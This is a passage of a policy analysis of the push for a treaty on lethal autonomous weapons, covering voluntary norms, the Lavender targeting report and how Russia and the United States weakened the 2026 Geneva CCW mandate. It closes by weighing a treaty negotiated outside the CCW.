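The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would be hard to enforce because autonomy develops gradually. A drone that needs its operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that does not, and a software update might remove the requirement. Anderson and Waxman also argued that law-abiding states would give up an advantage while others kept it.

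Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed an answer the same year, in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a treaty. Armed forces would keep tamper-resistant records of each attack and the human decision behind it, which investigators could check after a suspected violation. This might work between governments willing to submit to an inquiry, but it would not reveal much about a state that refused one.

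Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to make rules even if others stay out, partly to protect existing legal norms. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives this approach some support, because it made the mines disreputable even among some states that never joined. India's worry about stigma suggests that opponents also expect disapproval to have some effect. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. This is serious evidence for the opponents, because all five had accepted the ban in peacetime and turned against it when they felt threatened.

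### Voluntary norms

The main alternative to a treaty is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it pledge to conduct legal reviews of weapons, test them, train their users and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. It covers military AI more broadly than the treaty proposal, but it is not binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though Russia and China had not.

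Anderson and Waxman favour developing norms gradually in this way, because governments can revise them as they learn what the technology does. A declaration is also easier to join than a treaty, so it may bring in countries that build the weapons. But a government can ignore its promises without breaking the law, and a new administration can lose interest in them.

A separate series of summits on military AI has also produced no binding rules. The 2023 summit in The Hague issued a "Call to Action", and the 2024 summit in Seoul issued a "Blueprint for Action". Before the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots said that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough.

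The United States told Guterres that its declaration was "complementary but independent" of the CCW's work. Germany helps to implement the declaration and also asks for a protocol, so a state can support both. Japan wants effective rules without legally binding provisions, so for Japan voluntary norms are much closer to a substitute for a treaty.

### Whether the appeal asks too little

Guterres and Spoljaric have also faced pressure for stricter limits, though most of it concerns the two-tier approach generally. The coalition now called Stop Killer Robots began by calling for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, but has since accepted a two-tier treaty. Palestine wants a moratorium on developing any of these weapons until a treaty exists, and some delegations have proposed a moratorium on their use, according to a 2024 United Nations record of CCW discussions.

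Palestine also identified a loophole. If any human action after activation counts as intervention, a manufacturer could add a button that an operator presses without thinking and then deny that the weapon is autonomous. Palestine would disregard such "nominal human input". The ICRC's detailed proposal takes a similar approach, but the much shorter joint appeal does not address the problem.

A larger omission is software that recommends targets while people carry out the attack. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds approving each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, the human decision added very little, yet a treaty that used the ICRC's definition would not cover Lavender, because the system did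 not itself apply force.

Stop Killer Robots wants the same legal scrutiny for these tools, and warns that police and border forces often acquire technology developed for war. Widening the treaty would probably make agreement harder. Even the Philippines, which supports a binding ban on weapons outside human control, favours only voluntary norms for AI in navigation, combat management and precision guidance.

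## The 2026 deadline and what the Geneva talks produced

By March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the diplomat chairing the expert talks, had said that states would realistically miss the deadline, as Le Poidevin reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). He also pointed out that the deadline had never been part of his group's task. The experts only had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by September 2026 (UN, 2025), while Guterres and Spoljaric wanted the treaty itself that year.

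Guterres and Spoljaric originally asked states to conclude negotiations by 2026, but some later reports described an easier deadline. The Associated Press, for example, called 2026 Guterres's deadline "for launching negotiations". The Geneva conference did not launch negotiations.

### How long a treaty takes

The United States proposed five more years of talks, which would have lasted until about the next Review Conference. Bonnie Docherty, the senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, dismissed the proposal and said states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). She had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

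Her figure fits the precedents well. Norway opened talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted a text 15 months later, in May 2008. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to sign a landmine ban by the end of 1997, and they signed it that December. Even the CCW has worked at this speed. Its parties agreed in December 2002 to negotiate on explosive remnants of war (unexploded shells and bombs left after fighting) and adopted a protocol, the convention's most recent, in November 2003.

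The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, so neither shows that a coalition can win over the main military powers in 15 months. The 2003 protocol was easier for them to accept because it mostly concerns clearing up after a war. The CCW parties spent four years negotiating their own protocol on cluster munitions and gave up in 2011. Many states that had joined the 2008 ban refused to accept weaker rules.

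A group of willing states that started soon after October 2023 could therefore have met the 2026 deadline, but a forum where Russia and the United States could each block a treaty was very unlikely to. By the time Guterres and Spoljaric backed the Geneva conference in August 2026, only four months of the year were left.

### The proposals before the conference

In den Bosch told a UN preparatory committee that his group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's description of the weapons, its restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and its statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. It also said that Russia and the United States were among the states that had weakened the text.

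Two anonymous diplomatic sources told Reuters during the session that both countries had proposed late changes and deletions to a draft that most delegations supported. An unnamed person familiar with the talks later described the process to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch, which attends the talks, publicly made the same accusation.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed the one-year timetable that 50 states endorsed later that month. The proposal listed no prohibitions, and negotiators would have started from the September report, including its deletions. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser at Spoljaric's organisation, the ICRC, as saying he was encouraged that states were "responding to the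 joint appeal" by preparing such mandates. This is one of the few statements linking a government initiative to her call.

Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee handling the subject, released a compromise on 23 October that proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028, ending in a draft protocol. This was five more days than the seven states had proposed, spread over an extra year. Norway wanted a strong mandate for "prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt insisted on a fixed end date.

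Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year limit. Løvold reported that it told states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

### Russia's dispute over observers

The parties had to adopt an agenda before anyone could discuss Schialer's draft. Russia had stalled two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November by demanding limits on observer organisations, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. It wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole segment to stop if any state complained. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

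Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected to them.

On 16 November Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda as well. The talks went ahead informally to get around its veto, but without observers, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair to protest the exclusion of several countries outside the treaty.

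According to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024), Russia had used the same tactic two years earlier, when it forced the CCW's annual meeting into informal mode. The dispute was therefore partly about the EU and Ukraine, and Russia would probably have raised it whatever else was on the agenda. The dispute still used up time that supporters of a treaty needed.

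### How the text changed

A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the faster one-year plan. Løvold (2026) tracked the wording after that in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | The task in the draft |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
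| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The change with the greatest legal effect, dropping the promise of a binding result, came before the last two drafts. By 2:00 that promise was gone, and the final argument was about whether states would "negotiate" at all and whether the text would mention prohibitions and restrictions, the two parts of the treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric had requested.

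Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he publicly criticised the draft while reporting on it. But his account of that afternoon matches a draft Reuters saw on Friday, which would have had states "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Other news organisations confirmed the final verb.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that governments that wanted a treaty accepted the weaker text because they feared leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had publicly made a similar point on Friday: "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)). Brazil was one of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan. Rejecting the text would have left the CCW with no mandate on autonomous weapons, because the experts' previous mandate had expired.

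### The mandate that states adopted

Negotiators announced the deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. States are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems under international humanitarian law, and a group of governmental experts will report back in 2028. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding, so states could fulfil it with a protocol, a set of voluntary guidelines or a mixture of the two. They will need consensus again to adopt the instrument.

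The text goes slightly further than earlier mandates but falls far short of Schialer's draft. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to UN (2022) records. In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself.

"Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. Russia itself sponsored a 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which states adopted in 2024. But that resolution named a convention as the goal. The goal in Geneva is only "an instrument", and "elaborate" replaced "negotiate" there after an objection. A delegation that wants to resist treaty drafting in 2027 can cite that history.

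### Who weakened the text

Russia's role is better documented. Its delegates stated their conditions on observers in recorded meetings, and on the last day they repeatedly raised objections and proposed small amendments. Several diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering.

The evidence on the final edits is weaker. Løvold wrote that Russia "reportedly" objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates also said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both details are plausible, since Russia has long opposed new rules, but neither comes from a named witness.

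The United States resisted a binding treaty by different means. On the first day it proposed its five years of talks on optional guidelines. The diplomats who accused Russia of bad faith told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and describes the majority's concessions on Friday night as an attempt to win over both, but he attributes the last two deletions only to Russia. American pressure probably helped turn the protocol into an instrument of uncertain status, although the drafts alone don't show which delegation asked for that change.

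Løvold concluded that the two countries got what they had sought. Each does keep its veto, but the United States had also wanted five years and guidelines, and it instead accepted a report in two years, with a protocol still possible.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The Guardian put France and Germany in this group, although both had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. Politico reported more specifically that France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol. These may have been attempts at compromise, since wording close to the French idea appeared in the text on Friday night, but both governments still gave ground on the central demand.

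The Guardian reported that China, Iran and Ukraine expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, so the division was not simply between military powers and other states.

### The verdicts on the outcome

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry said that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. That is a fair description of the mandate, but the ministry had an obvious interest in calling the conference a success because a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over it.

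Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it as a success or a disappointment, given Guterres's hope for a binding deal in 2026.

The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a negotiating mandate and renewed its call for binding rules. The organisations behind the joint appeal described the same decision quite differently. The ICRC was measuring the result against what it had asked for. Nakamitsu's tone was warmer, which may be because she has to work with every member state on whatever comes next.

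Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The deal aimed at less than a protocol, so states should have rejected it by the test the coalition set in October. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the deal "an empty agreement". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome called into question "the viability of the current negotiating framework".

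Schwarz's criticism is harder to answer than the complaint about delay. If Russia and the United States keep their current positions, two more years of drafting will not by itself produce a binding text. The Swiss reading depends on at least one of them changing its position, or on both tolerating a protocol they do not intend to join.

On 24 November, three days after the conference, Spoljaric addressed a high-level Security Council debate in New York on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. She argued that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). That principle covers more than autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States are permanent members of the Council and can veto its resolutions, so it is no easier a route to binding rules than the CCW. Spoljaric will also lose her partner in the appeal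 when Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Two days before the Geneva conference opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, said in a radio interview that she did not expect Russia and the United States to accept legal restrictions there, Løvold reported. She urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process", modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Some campaign groups at the conference also wanted to leave the consensus system, and Løvold wrote afterwards that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. In den Bosch had raised the same possibility in March, but as a risk.

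Both earlier treaties followed disappointments in the CCW. In 1996 its parties restricted landmines but did not ban them, and Canada began its own process that October. In November 2006 the parties failed to agree to negotiate a cluster munitions treaty, and Norway announced separate talks as the conference ended.

After the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, Clare Conboy of Stop Killer Robots said she expected countries such as New Zealand or Austria to begin negotiations outside the UN (Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021)). Austria instead led resolutions in the General Assembly, and in 2026 both countries sponsored the seven-state proposal inside the CCW. A separate treaty needs a government willing to host the talks, pay for much of the diplomacy and strain relations with its allies. The most prominent calls for such a treaty in November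 came from campaigners and a national Red Cross society, which cannot take on that role. The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028.

A treaty without the main military powers would not legally bind them, but its members would have to stop making and buying the prohibited weapons, which could shrink the export market. The stigma of a ban might also influence companies in countries that did not join. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban on them. But the stigma did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions from its stockpile to Ukraine in 2023.

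Autonomous weapons would be a harder case, because investigators could not recognise a violation as easily as a landmine or the remains of a cluster bomb. The major powers also expect far more from military AI than they did from cluster bombs in 2008, so they would have stronger reasons to ignore disapproval. A treaty could still matter to countries such as Germany or Brazil if they joined, because it would govern what their forces buy and how they use it. NATO members would need rules for fighting alongside the United States, like those in the cluster munition treaty.

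States could try this without abandoning the Geneva talks. CCW talks on cluster munitions continued while Norway led the separate process, and governments that wanted a ban could then block a weaker CCW protocol. Russia, China, India and the United States have never joined the 1997 landmine ban, but all four accepted the CCW's weaker 1996 restrictions on landmines.
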